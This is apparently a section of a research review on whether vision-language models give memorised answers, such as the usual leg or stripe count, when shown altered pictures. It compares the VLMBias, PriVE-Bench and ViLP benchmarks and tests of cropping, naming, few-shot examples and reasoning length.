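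Among real entities, susceptibility fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data. The rank correlation for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in ranks. Entities that often appeared with their answers nearly always had low susceptibility, but the others ranged from low to high, so training frequency is a weak predictor of susceptibility for any particular obscure entity.

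The choice of contexts makes these results less relevant to conflicts than they first appear. Only six of the 600 contexts name a given entity, and two of those six deny an answer instead of stating one. The other 594 are about different entities. Contexts that named the entity were usually more persuasive, but they would have to be 99 times as persuasive on average to account for half of its susceptibility score. The score therefore mostly reflects how much unrelated sentences affect the answer. A model has no memorised capital for an invented country, so a sentence about the capital of Peru might lead it to answer "Lima". This is an effect of familiarity, but it differs from keeping a memorised answer when a sentence contradicts it.

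Comparing real and invented names also can't distinguish the gate account from the strength account, because a model has no stored capital for an invented country and both accounts predict that its answers will be easier to change. The correlation among real entities is more useful, but the researchers did not restrict it to facts that the model could recall. They also approximated each answer by its first token, which can hide a change if the stored and supplied answers begin with the same token. With closed questions, words such as "not" and "definitely" may also push the model towards "no" or "yes" whatever the sentence is about.

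*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses a score based on the one by Du and colleagues to compare popularity with another property of facts, whether they change over time or are disputed. Models were harder to persuade about changing or disputed facts, and this property predicted persuasion more consistently than popularity did. A logo's stripe count rarely changes, so by this measure it should be one of the easier facts to override with a sentence, even for a famous brand.

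### Invented entities in recent models

Invented names can also make a task harder when there is no conflict. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each document, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the documents coherent, so if a text gave nine injured and five dead out of 14 casualties, the new numbers also had to add up. The model could answer most of the questions from the document alone, and for the rest it had to recognise that the document did not give the answer.

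All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open models, did worse on the invented versions when the question required reasoning and the replacements changed the answer. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7.0 points on these questions overall and 11.3 points on those requiring inference other than arithmetic or reasoning about time. The largest drop for any model on one type of question was 15.7 points. However, when models gave a wrong answer about an invented version, it was rarely the answer from the original document. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models reason in some way other than by supplying the stored answer.

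The invented documents do not mention the original entities, so a model is unlikely to recall facts about those entities. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model would give the memorised capital of Poland when a document names the wrong one. But it shows a problem with using invented entities as a baseline. If unfamiliar subjects are also harder for a VLM to process, it may miscount the stripes on an invented logo more often than those on the Adidas logo. Comparing accuracy alone would then understate any tendency to give memorised answers for Adidas, and could even make the Adidas logo look easier.

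### From a contradicting sentence to an altered picture

In the capitals experiment, the name and the contradiction are separate words, so a researcher can replace "Poland" with "Palau" and leave "London" unchanged. In an altered logo, the stripes both identify the brand and supply the number that contradicts the stored fact. Replacing Adidas with another brand usually also changes how the stripes look, so a difference in results between two brands in pictures is much harder to attribute to familiarity than a difference between two countries in sentences.

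Editing an image can also make the entity harder to recognise. For example, a fourth stripe makes the logo look less like the Adidas logo. Text experiments largely avoid this problem because they spell out the name, so the word "Poland" is just as readable when the text gives a false capital.

The two tasks also differ in how the model obtains the competing answer. A text model that answers "Warsaw" could have copied "London" from the prompt, but a VLM has to work out "four" from the stripes, and one that answers "three" may never have done so. The evidence account, in which the stored fact determines the answer because the visual signal is weak, has no close equivalent in these text experiments.

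Finally, the right answer in a text conflict isn't always clear. Warsaw is the capital of Poland even if the prompt contains a statement to the contrary, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt leaves the task ambiguous. A model that answers "Warsaw" may be rejecting a false statement, and it may do so more readily for a country it knows well. A question about how many stripes are visible in a picture has only one correct answer, and giving it doesn't require the model to accept anything false about the usual Adidas logo. Some of the popularity effect in text could therefore come from models justifiably rejecting false statements, which should matter less when the question is clearly about the picture. Experiments that show a building and contradict a fact about it in a sentence keep the name and the contradiction apart, but they have the same ambiguity.

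## Benchmark comparisons of famous, less famous and invented subjects

One way to look for a popularity effect in pictures is to alter subjects of different fame and compare the bias rates. VLMBias, built by Vo and colleagues, covers seven kinds of subject, which they list from most to least popular, ending with one they invented. PriVE-Bench and ViLP also cover many subjects. In all three benchmarks, however, the task changes along with the subject, so a difference in scores could have several causes besides familiarity.

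### Pictures and questions in VLMBias

VLMBias has 464 pictures at three sizes each, for a total of 1,392 images. The pictures of animals and logos look like photographs. The researchers had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, list 100 well-known animal species. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that can generate images, then produced a side view of each animal and added a leg. The researchers kept 91 of these pictures, 23 of birds with three legs and 68 of mammals with five. The logos belong to only five brands, three of cars and two of shoes, and appear on a vehicle or a shoe. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o edited the logos, for example by adding a fifth ring to Audi's. People reviewed every generated image and rejected any that looked poor or debatable.

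The researchers drew the other five kinds of subject with code, which gave them exact control over each edit:

- **Flags:** they added or removed one star or stripe on 20 national flags.
- **Chess pieces:** they removed or replaced one piece in the starting position of chess or xiangqi (Chinese chess).
- **Game boards:** they added or removed one row or column on a chess, xiangqi, Sudoku or Go board.
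- **Optical illusions:** they used six classics, such as the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Half of the images show the original illusion, and half show a version in which the usual answer is false.
- **Invented grids:** each cell contains dots or tally marks, which increase in number from the edge to the centre, and one cell breaks the pattern.

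Most images come with two counting questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." These questions are deliberately neutral, so they don't name the animal, and they describe Nike's swooshes as "stylized curves". Many earlier benchmarks mentioned the subject or the expected answer in the question, so a wrong answer could have come from the text rather than the picture. A third, yes-or-no question does mention the usual number: "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"

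All five models passed the check on 66 unaltered images, but these covered only a sample of the subjects, which include 91 animals. The models also answered the yes/no question correctly for every unaltered image, but a model that always answers "yes" would get the same score.

### Results by domain

The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. The table gives their average results, with subjects listed in the researchers' order of popularity. The last column is the bias rate divided by the share of wrong answers.

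| Domain | Images | Accuracy | Bias rate | Share of errors that match the expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 273 | 2.12% | 94.14% | 96% |
| Logos | 207 | 6.13% | 92.99% | 99% |
| Flags | 120 | 9.25% | 88.92% | 98% |
| Chess pieces | 144 | 26.25% | 67.92% | 92% |
| Game boards | 84 | 2.26% | 93.45% | 96% |
| Optical illusions | 396 | 50.87% | 49.05% | (yes/no) |
| Invented grids | 168 | 22.44% | 43.45% | 56% |
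| Average of the seven | | 17.05% | 75.70% | |

The illusion questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The models' overall accuracy of 50.87% combines 78.02% on the original illusions with 23.74% on the altered ones, so they gave the memorised answer up to 76% of the time on altered illusions. The published bias rate of 49.05% is almost the same as the overall error rate, so it appears to include wrong answers about the original illusions too.

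Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception. In the earlier check it had named every illusion and given its standard answer, but it didn't always give those answers in the test, where it scored 43% on the original illusions and 66% on the altered ones.

Across the five domains other than illusions and grids, the average accuracy is 9.2% and the average bias rate is 87.5%. These domains are the most relevant to recall because only in them do models count parts of real subjects.

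At least 92% of errors on real subjects matched the usual number. On the grids, 56% of errors matched the surrounding pattern. The errors on real subjects therefore don't look like ordinary miscounting. Game boards show this most clearly, because a model that miscounted the lines on a Go board might answer 17, 18, 20 or 21, but the models nearly always gave the board's standard size. Errors on an animal with one extra leg are harder to interpret, because a model that overlooks one leg also gives the usual number. The grids are an imperfect baseline because the model has to find the right cell before it can count.

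The yes/no results support the same conclusion. On altered images, the five models answered correctly only 25.11% of the time, ranging from 21% to 30%. A model that noticed something unusual about the legs but couldn't count them could still have said that the animal didn't have four. However, the question mentions the usual number, which may have encouraged the models to agree. The bias rate was also high on the neutral counting questions, which don't mention that number.

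People did much better on the animals, the only domain with human scores. Vo and colleagues showed 78 participants ten animal pictures each, half of them altered. Participants saw each picture for a fixed time and then chose an answer from a list.

| Viewing time | Accuracy on altered animals | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 82.86% | 14.29% |
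| 2 seconds | 93.75% | 5.00% |

The alterations were therefore easy to see, given a second or two. With only a fifth of a second, people gave the usual number about a third of the time, which fits the evidence account, in which a weak visual signal leads to memorised answers. But the models did far worse than even the people who had a fifth of a second. Increasing the longer side of the images from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised the models' average accuracy across the benchmark by less than three points.

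### Does the bias rate follow popularity?

At first glance, the results seem to show a popularity effect. The bias rate falls across the first four domains, from 94% for animals to 68% for chess pieces, and is lowest for the invented grids. The researchers' order has a rank correlation of 0.79 with the published bias rates.

Much of that correlation depends on the illusions and grids. The grids have no memorised answer, and the published figure for illusions includes unaltered ones. Leaving out the grids and using a bias rate of 76% for the illusions lowers the correlation to 0.54, which could easily be chance with only six domains. Game boards are the clearest exception, because they come fifth in the order but have a bias rate almost as high as that of animals.

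The order is also questionable, since it isn't obvious that a puma, one of the animals in the benchmark, is more popular than a chessboard. Subjects within a domain can differ greatly in fame, so a single rank for all animals or all flags is a poor guide to how famous any one of them is.

The tasks also differ. Counting a bird's legs means finding three thin shapes, while counting the pieces on a chessboard can mean keeping track of about 30. Results for Moondream-2B, a small model with a counting function, suggest how much this matters. The function marks the position of each object it finds, and the number of marks is taken as the answer. The model therefore can't simply give a remembered number, although its memory of what an animal looks like could still affect where it puts the marks. It scored 74% on animals, 55% on flags, 35% on chess pieces, 17% on logos and 2% on game boards. The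 five leading models scored about 2% on both animals and game boards, but probably for different reasons, since a model that marks each part can usually count the legs but rarely the rows and columns.

The chess results also vary widely between models. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were each right about 9% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, were right 43% and 44% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had bias rates of 80% and 85%, not far below their rates for flags and logos. The low average bias rate for chess pieces therefore comes mostly from the reasoning models and is weak evidence that chess is less familiar than flags.

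### Comparisons within a domain

Among comparisons that keep the task more similar, the largest difference in accuracy is between logos on cars (0.44%) and logos on shoes (17.57%). Nike and Adidas are unlikely to be much less familiar to these models than Audi. Vo and colleagues suggest that the car logos were harder because they take up less of the picture. The 17-point gap between these groups of very famous brands is larger than the seven-point gap between animals and flags.

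Visual differences may explain other gaps too. The models were right about 1.01% of birds and 2.50% of mammals, perhaps because birds have thinner legs. They were right about 11.79% of flags with an altered number of stars but only 4.52% of those with an altered number of stripes, perhaps because stars usually stand apart while stripes touch each other.

Chess and xiangqi come closest to a comparison of familiarity. Both games start with 32 pieces, and the researchers used the same kinds of edits and questions for each. Western chess is probably better known to models trained mostly on English text, so a popularity effect should make them worse at counting its pieces in an altered position. On average, the models did slightly better on chess, at 30% against 23% for xiangqi. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on xiangqi (36% against 17%), as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a smaller margin.

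This is weak evidence against a popularity effect. The researchers didn't measure the models' familiarity with each game, and they report accuracy for the two games but not separate bias rates. The games' pieces also look very different. Xiangqi pieces are flat discs marked with Chinese characters, which might be harder for a model to tell apart regardless of its familiarity with the game.

### Larger and newer models

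Larger models generally store more facts, so they should have higher bias rates if greater familiarity leads to more memorised answers. Vo and colleagues tested smaller and larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias rate | Other answers | Accuracy on flags | Accuracy on invented grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 12% | 59% | 29% | 19% | 3% |
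| Pixtral-Large (124B) | 14% | 72% | 14% | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 53% | 31% | 24% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14% | 68% | 18% | 11% | 20% |

Both larger models had higher bias rates than the smaller ones but similar overall accuracy, because more of their errors were the expected wrong answer and fewer were scattered. They were also better at the invented grids and worse at the flags, as one would expect if larger models are better at reading pictures but have also memorised more about real subjects. This pattern is probably the best evidence in VLMBias that knowledge contributes to the errors, because both sizes of model were tested on the same pictures.

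The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Accuracy on logos fell from 13% to 8% in the larger Qwen model but rose from 1% to 8% in the larger Pixtral. The comparison also covers only two pairs of models, and developers may train models of different sizes differently. Separate bias rates for each domain would help test the pattern. In the text experiments on capitals, larger models gave more memorised answers about less frequent countries. A similar rise for less famous flags would be much stronger evidence than a rise in the average bias rate.

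Results from two later models, both from 2025, suggest that more knowledge doesn't always mean more memorised answers. GPT-5 had a bias rate of 57% and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 54%, well below the 74% to 77% of the five earlier models, though the two later models probably know at least as much about subjects such as chickens and Adidas.

Their accuracy improved unevenly. Grok 4 was right only 18% of the time, so it mostly gave other wrong answers instead. GPT-5 was right 31% of the time, but much of this came from scoring 85% on chess pieces, and it scored only 5% on animals and 15% on logos. (For both GPT-5 and Grok 4, the paper lists the same score for game boards as for grids, so some of those figures may be copying errors.) The small open models from 2026 that Li and colleagues tested also scored near zero on the animals.

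### Brands and common objects in PriVE-Bench

A newer benchmark, PriVE-Bench, gives a different result for model size. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,469 altered images and their originals. Excluding the medical scans, about 60% of the originals came from the web and the rest from image generators. The researchers classified each answer as correct, biased or other, so their "prior-following error rate" is the same measure as the bias rate.

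| Domain | What the researchers altered | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Bias rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object existence | Removed an expected part | 84% | 53% | 43% |
| Counting | Changed the number of parts or objects | 83% | 17% | 78% |
| Fashion | Changed a logo or monogram | 66% | 30% | 68% |
| Common objects | Changed a usual feature | 86% | 54% | 46% |
| Medical scans | Took the tumour region from another type of scan | 53% | 35% | 59% |

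The fashion images are the closest to the Adidas example, and their bias rate is 22 points higher than that of common objects. This gap alone doesn't establish that famous brands lead to more memorised answers than everyday things do, because the rate is highest for counting, where many questions are about category facts, such as how many wings a bird has.

The fashion questions may also be harder. The models got about a third of them wrong even on unaltered images, compared with 14% of questions about common objects. Some of the biased answers could come from models that couldn't make out the logo or hadn't learned the brand. These scores are averages over all the questions in a domain. A fairer comparison of brands and objects would keep only the items that a model answered correctly before the alteration.

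The questions for altered and unaltered images may also differ in difficulty. GPT-5 was right about 85% of altered common objects but only 73% of unaltered ones. An alteration shouldn't make an object easier to describe correctly, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure only the effect of the alteration.

The prompts also make the effect of familiarity harder to measure. In the main test, Sun and colleagues stated the usual answer before asking about the picture. They did this to put the models under pressure, and they describe the benchmark as a stress test rather than a picture of normal use. A model could repeat the stated answer even for a brand it had never encountered, which would raise the bias rate for obscure brands and hide some of the difference between them and famous ones. VLMBias avoids this by asking neutral questions, so the two benchmarks' bias rates aren't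 directly comparable.

The medical scans involve no memorised fact about an entity. The researchers took two aligned scans of the same brain, made with different MRI settings, and copied the tumour region from one into the other. They count the answer that fits the rest of the scan as biased. A model can reach that answer from the surrounding image, as it can with the invented grids in VLMBias.

PriVE-Bench includes a smaller and a larger version of three open models. The larger version had a lower bias rate for Qwen3-VL (59%, compared with 66%) and InternVL3.5 (60%, compared with 69%), but a higher one for Gemma 3 (61%, compared with 54%). For the fashion images alone, the larger version's rate was seven points higher for Qwen3-VL, four points higher for Gemma 3 and one point lower for InternVL3.5. Larger models may therefore give more memorised answers about brands even when they give fewer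 overall. However, these differences are small, and the explicit prompts make it hard to tell whether they come from stored knowledge.

The benchmark also tests whether the altered detail was too small for the models to use, by repeating the question with a crop or an enlarged view of the relevant part. With an enlarged view, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose by 12 points and its bias rate fell by 11. GPT-5 gained about four points from a crop. The six open models gained little or became less accurate, even with the better of the two views for each model. If a poor view of the detail were the main cause of memorised answers, enlarging it should have helped more models.

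### Questions with a strong expected answer in ViLP

VLMBias starts with well-known subjects and alters them. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with questions that strongly suggest one answer. Its benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions, each with three pictures. One picture fits the expected answer, while the other two make different answers correct. For example, a question about the shape of a soccer ball comes with a picture of a ring-shaped ball. Before each question, the prompt states a fact that points to the expected answer.

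For a question Q and a picture I that contradicts the expected answer, the design has two main requirements:

P(expected answer | Q) is high, and P(expected answer | Q, I) is low.

The researchers used these as guidelines and applied them using human judgement, without numerical cut-offs. They made the pictures with image generators and sometimes had to produce hundreds before one matched the answer they wanted.

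Unlike VLMBias, ViLP tested GPT-4o on the questions without any pictures, and the model gave the expected answer 92% of the time. With the added facts removed too, this fell to 71%. The lower figure better reflects what the model knew, because the added fact can give the answer away. Without a picture, GPT-4o almost never gave either of the other two answers, so a model has to look at the picture to get those right.

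People were right about 98% of the pictures that contradicted the expected answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the models at 70%, and GPT-4o scored 66%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The scores are far higher than those in VLMBias, but many of the alterations are also larger, and Vo and colleagues found only 12 counting questions among the 300. They also object that some questions are ambiguous. One asks which animal in the picture stores fat in its humps, and the picture shows a horse with humps, which is arguably no longer a horse.

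The added facts raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56% to 66%, perhaps because they clarified what the question was about, but lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, from 42% to 35%. This makes it hard to predict how much the explicit prompts in PriVE-Bench raised or lowered its bias rates.

ViLP as it stands provides little evidence about popularity. It mixes questions about named entities, such as who created E = mc², with questions about categories such as giraffes and soccer balls. It groups them by the kind of alteration rather than by how well known the subject is. Luo and colleagues also report accuracy without a bias rate, so it isn't clear how many errors were memorised answers.

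For each model, a researcher could use the text-only check to split ViLP's questions into those the model answers as expected without a picture and those it doesn't, then compare bias rates on the altered pictures. This would measure familiarity with the fact itself, although the two groups of questions might still differ in other ways.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of these three benchmarks makes the same alteration to popular and obscure subjects and reports a bias rate for each group. Studies that test recall without a conflicting picture, such as PopQA, don't provide this comparison either, because they don't measure w, the chance that a model gives the number it has recalled instead of the one in the picture.

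The flags in VLMBias are the most suitable existing material for this comparison. Their star and stripe counts are entity facts, and some of the 20 flags are probably much better known than others. The researchers also drew the flag edits with code, which avoids a problem with using image generators to edit famous logos. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. If a generator often fails to change famous logos, their alterations could differ from those of obscure logos, and this difference might look like an effect of familiarity.

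Vo and colleagues report only average scores for stars and stripes, so readers can't tell from the published results whether a flag's fame matters. To test this, a researcher would first ask each model how many stars or stripes a flag has without showing it. The researcher would then pair better-known flags with lesser-known ones that have a similar number of elements, since a model may be more likely to miss one extra star among 50 than among four.

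Twenty flags are also too few. Suppose the true bias rates are 80% for famous flags and 50% for obscure ones, as in the earlier example of the strength account. By a standard calculation with one altered picture per flag, each group would need about 36 flags for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate for obscure flags were 65%, each group would need about 135. Showing the same flag at three sizes doesn't solve this, because it adds images but no new subjects.

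The other domains are less suitable for this comparison. All five logo brands are famous, so there is no obscure group. There are 91 animals, but whole categories of animals share the same leg count, so a model's knowledge of it should depend little on how famous the species is.

The alteration would also have to be easy enough for models to detect some of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the usual number of legs for every altered animal in VLMBias. At that 100% bias rate, a more familiar animal could not produce more memorised answers. A clearer change, such as two extra stripes instead of one, might lower the rate enough for a difference between famous and obscure subjects to appear.

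## Changing the cues, instructions or reasoning for the same altered image

An altered Adidas logo differs from an altered chessboard in the subject, the number to count and the size of the parts. An experimenter can avoid these differences by keeping the same altered subject and changing only its context, such as the background, the wording of the question or the examples shown beforehand. The subject's fame, the memorised answer and the correct answer then stay the same, so none of them can explain a change in the bias rate.

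In the earlier formula, r × k × w, r is the chance that the model recognises the subject. Hiding most of the subject should lower r, and naming it should raise r. Instructions and examples should mainly affect w, the chance that the model gives the number it recalls instead of the one in the picture. These experiments keep the subject's fame fixed, so they can show whether recognition leads to memorised answers, but not whether it does so more often for famous subjects.

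### Removing the background

Vo and colleagues removed the background from the altered images in VLMBias and asked the same counting questions. For animals and logos, they cut out the target with a segmentation program. For the drawn subjects, they used code to remove the surroundings or make them look very different. In a follow-up test that they describe as similar, the cropped pictures show only the lower half of each animal, so the "background" they removed included much of the subject itself.

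Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the average bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias rate | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% → 41% | 77% → 40% | 7% → 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% → 43% | 77% → 40% | 7% → 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% → 40% | 77% → 33% | 10% → 28% |
| o3 | 19% → 35% | 75% → 35% | 7% → 30% |
| o4-mini | 20% → 33% | 74% → 28% | 6% → 39% |

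Correct answers rose by only about half as much as memorised answers fell. Other errors made up the difference, especially for o4-mini, which gave far fewer memorised answers but was right only 12 points more often.

These averages include the optical illusions and the invented grids, and the paper doesn't give separate results for each domain. Removing the cells around the target in a grid takes away a visual pattern, not a recognisable entity. The fall in memorised answers about real subjects is still large, because even if the bias rate for illusions and grids had fallen to zero, the average for the other five domains would have dropped by at least 38 points, from 87% to 49% or less. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because if the models had become perfect on illusions and grids, a rise of only four points in the other domains would produce the published average.

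### Adding the subject's name

Vo and colleagues also made the subject easier to recognise by adding a strip with its name, such as "Adidas", above each picture, without changing the picture. Average accuracy fell by 4.5 points, to 12.56%. The drop ranged from 2.7 points for GPT-4.1 to 6.6 for o4-mini. The paper gives no bias rates for this test. The test also had no control with an irrelevant word in the strip, so part of the drop could come from the added text itself.

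A related test put the name in the question instead, so that "the left shoe" became "the left Nike shoe". This left the image exactly as it was. Vo and colleagues tried it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, whose average bias rates were:

| Domain | Neutral question | Question with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Logos | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 82.3% | 89.0% |
| Chess pieces | 69.4% | 91.0% |
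| Game boards | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Optical illusions | 47.0% | 48.6% |
| Invented grids | 40.5% | 44.6% |

Names made no difference for animals and logos, but bias rates there were already too high to rise much. The largest change was for chess pieces, where o4-mini's bias rate rose from 54% to 84% and its accuracy fell from 44% to 16%. The slight rise for the invented grids can't come from knowledge of an entity, so more specific wording may have a small effect of its own.

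The chess result is hard to explain under the gate account, in which recognition simply switches recall on. Both models had correctly identified the unaltered subjects in the earlier check, so they probably could have recognised chess without its name in the question. Yet including the name led to more memorised answers. Perhaps a name in text prompts recall of the stored number more strongly than a picture does, or perhaps it makes the model less inclined to count.

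The same method could test the effect of familiarity directly. If models give more memorised answers about famous flags only because they recognise those flags more often, naming every flag in the question should close most of the gap between famous and obscure ones. A gap that remained among flags whose star counts the model can recall would support the strength account.

### Less recognition or easier counting?

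Removing the background also makes the target easier to find. A crop of five legs contains little else, and the legs may fill more of the frame. The evidence account would then explain the improvement even if recognition did not change, because the model relies less on the stored fact when the visual signal is stronger.

One way to separate the two explanations is to show only the cropped legs and ask, "How many legs does this puma have?" The legs would be just as easy to find, but the question would identify the animal. If the memorised answers came back, the crop had mainly worked by hiding the puma, and if they stayed rare, it had mainly made the legs easier to count. Vo and colleagues tested crops and names separately but don't report combining them.

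Some of their other results favour the recognition explanation. They trained a probe to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using the output of LLaVA-OneVision-S's vision encoder. The probe classified 95% of full pictures and 96% of cropped ones correctly, so cropping hardly changed how much information about the legs was in the encoder's output. But with cropping, the share of five-legged animals for which the model answered "four" fell from 99% to 78%. Its accuracy across both kinds of animal also fell, from 50% to 42%, so it replaced memorised answers with other mistakes. These results come from a single small model.

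Telling models where to look without hiding the subject barely improved their accuracy. When Vo and colleagues told the five main models to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and then answer, accuracy on animals rose by less than one point. They also mapped the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on an Audi logo with five rings. In the last layer, the model attended strongly to all five rings but still answered "4". The models may not have been able to locate the legs as instructed, and strong attention to a ring doesn't prove that the model counted it.

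Sun and colleagues' results in PriVE-Bench fit this pattern. Crops and enlarged views barely helped the six open models. The prompt still stated the usual fact, so cropping couldn't remove the memorised answer as it might in VLMBias.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the missing control in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They matched each visual token to the words it most resembles inside the model. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some tokens match "peacock" and others match "leg". They blocked the "peacock" tokens while the model produced its answer. As a control, they blocked the same number of tokens chosen at random from parts of the picture that matched neither word. If the model only needed less clutter, both kinds of blocking should have helped.

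| Accuracy at counting legs | Nothing blocked | Identity tokens blocked | Random tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 41% | 59% | 37% |

Only blocking the identity tokens improved the scores, which combine 90 ordinary animals with 110 altered ones. Qwen3-VL-32B became about five points less accurate on the ordinary animals, as one would expect if recognising an animal normally helps the model answer. Together with the combined scores, that drop implies that its accuracy on the altered animals rose from about 3% to about 32%.

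This is the best evidence here that recognition itself contributes to memorised answers, but the control isn't perfect. Tokens that match "peacock" probably lie on the bird's body, next to the legs, while the random ones can be anywhere. Blocking the body may therefore isolate the legs in a way that blocking patches of grass does not. A stricter control would block random tokens that are as close to the legs as the "peacock" tokens. The paper also reports only accuracy for this test, not bias rates.

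### Instructions and repeated answers

Even if recognition triggers a memorised number, an instruction might stop the model from using it. Vo and colleagues told models to rely only on what was visible, not on prior knowledge, and average accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Asking the models to double-check their first answer raised it by 2.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most, at just over four points each.

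Repeated runs suggest that a second look changed so little because most of the models' errors recur when they answer again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini answered every question five times, and on average 93% of the answers to a question were the same. Their average score was only 27% even when at least one correct answer in five attempts was enough for credit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated its confidence in its answers at 98%, and o4-mini rated its confidence at 85%.

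Showing the ordinary animal next to its altered version didn't solve the problem either. When asked whether the two had the same number of legs, the five models correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time. The number of legs differed in every pair, though, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would also do badly. Adding pairs of identical pictures would show how much of the result comes from that tendency.

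### Examples of altered animals

Another way to override recall is to show a model that animals in the test can have unusual numbers of legs. Vo and colleagues placed two labelled pictures before each question, one of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal. In one further version, they added that someone had verified the labels. In another, they also warned the model that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs.

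| Altered animals | o4-mini, accuracy | o4-mini, bias rate | GPT-4.1, accuracy | GPT-4.1, bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.2% | 97% | 10% | 80% |
| Two examples | 2% | 81% | 25% | 71% |
| Two examples with "verified" labels | 3% | 78% | 24% | 73% |
| The same, with a warning | 8% | 13% | 61% | 30% |

o4-mini was the only model that did not improve with examples, although the paper's main text says that examples do not help. o4-mini's replies sometimes questioned whether the labels were right. GPT-4.1 improved by 16 points with two examples and by 51 points with the warning.

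With the warning, o4-mini almost never gave the memorised answer, but about 79% of its answers were neither the usual number nor the correct one. Suppressing recall is therefore not enough if the model can't count the legs. GPT-4.1's success may overstate how well it counted. Most of the altered animals in the test had five legs, like the one in the examples, so a model that answered "five" every time would have scored 75%.

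Wang and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 13 open models from five families on five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, judging an object's direction, and judging its position. Each question came with up to 32 examples, chosen so that every possible answer appeared about equally often. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on animals with altered leg counts rose from 4% to 36%, and Gemma-4-31B's rose from 21% to 70%. On animals in altered colours, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 70% to 97%.

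Qwen3-VL-32B scored 32% at counting legs without examples and 54% with 16. The longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gain, because the score was only 28% when blank images replaced the pictures in the examples. Examples of counting circles raised the score to 44%, about half the usual gain, even though they show nothing about animals. Examples may therefore work partly by making it clear that the task is to count. They also shifted the model's attention from the tokens that identified the animal to those that showed its legs or colour.

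But examples did not help every model count. For the larger model in each family, the results on ordinary and altered animals together were:

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 42% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 30% | 31% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30% | 31% |

The paper's figures for Qwen3-VL-32B are not fully consistent. It reports an overall gain of 21 points, but its separate results for altered and ordinary animals imply a gain of about 15. Both figures are well above zero. Without examples, the model got only about 68% of ordinary animals right, so some of its errors on altered ones are probably plain miscounts.

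Wang and colleagues think that Vo and colleagues saw little benefit because they used too few examples with too little variety in the answers. The two studies also differ in other ways:

| | Vo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o4-mini and GPT-4.1 | 13 open models, mostly tested without extended reasoning |
| Examples per question | 2 | Up to 32 |
| Leg counts in the examples | Four and five | One to five |
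| Animals in the test | Altered only, with three or five legs | Ordinary and altered, with one to five legs |

The number and variety of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the same two examples helped GPT-4.1 far more than o4-mini. The model also matters, as it does in the newer study, where two model families gained almost nothing from 16 examples.

The choice of altered animals probably matters too. Wang and colleagues found that examples helped less with four or five legs than with fewer, and three quarters of the animals in VLMBias have five. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from testing animals whose legs are harder to count. In a separate test with plain shapes, examples didn't reliably help the models count eight to 16 items. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples can bring out an ability that a memorised answer was hiding, but can't give a model an ability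 it lacks.

Neither study tested the other's models. Giving o4-mini 16 varied examples and Qwen3-VL-32B the original two would show how much of the difference comes from the examples. The result would mainly apply to category facts, such as how many legs a bird has, and neither study tried examples on logos or flags.

### Longer reasoning

Some models reason in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice the alteration. Vo and colleagues sorted answers from o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 by the length of this reasoning. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 40%, then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so the longest reasoning came with fewer memorised answers but more errors of other kinds. o3 used no reasoning tokens for 36% of questions.

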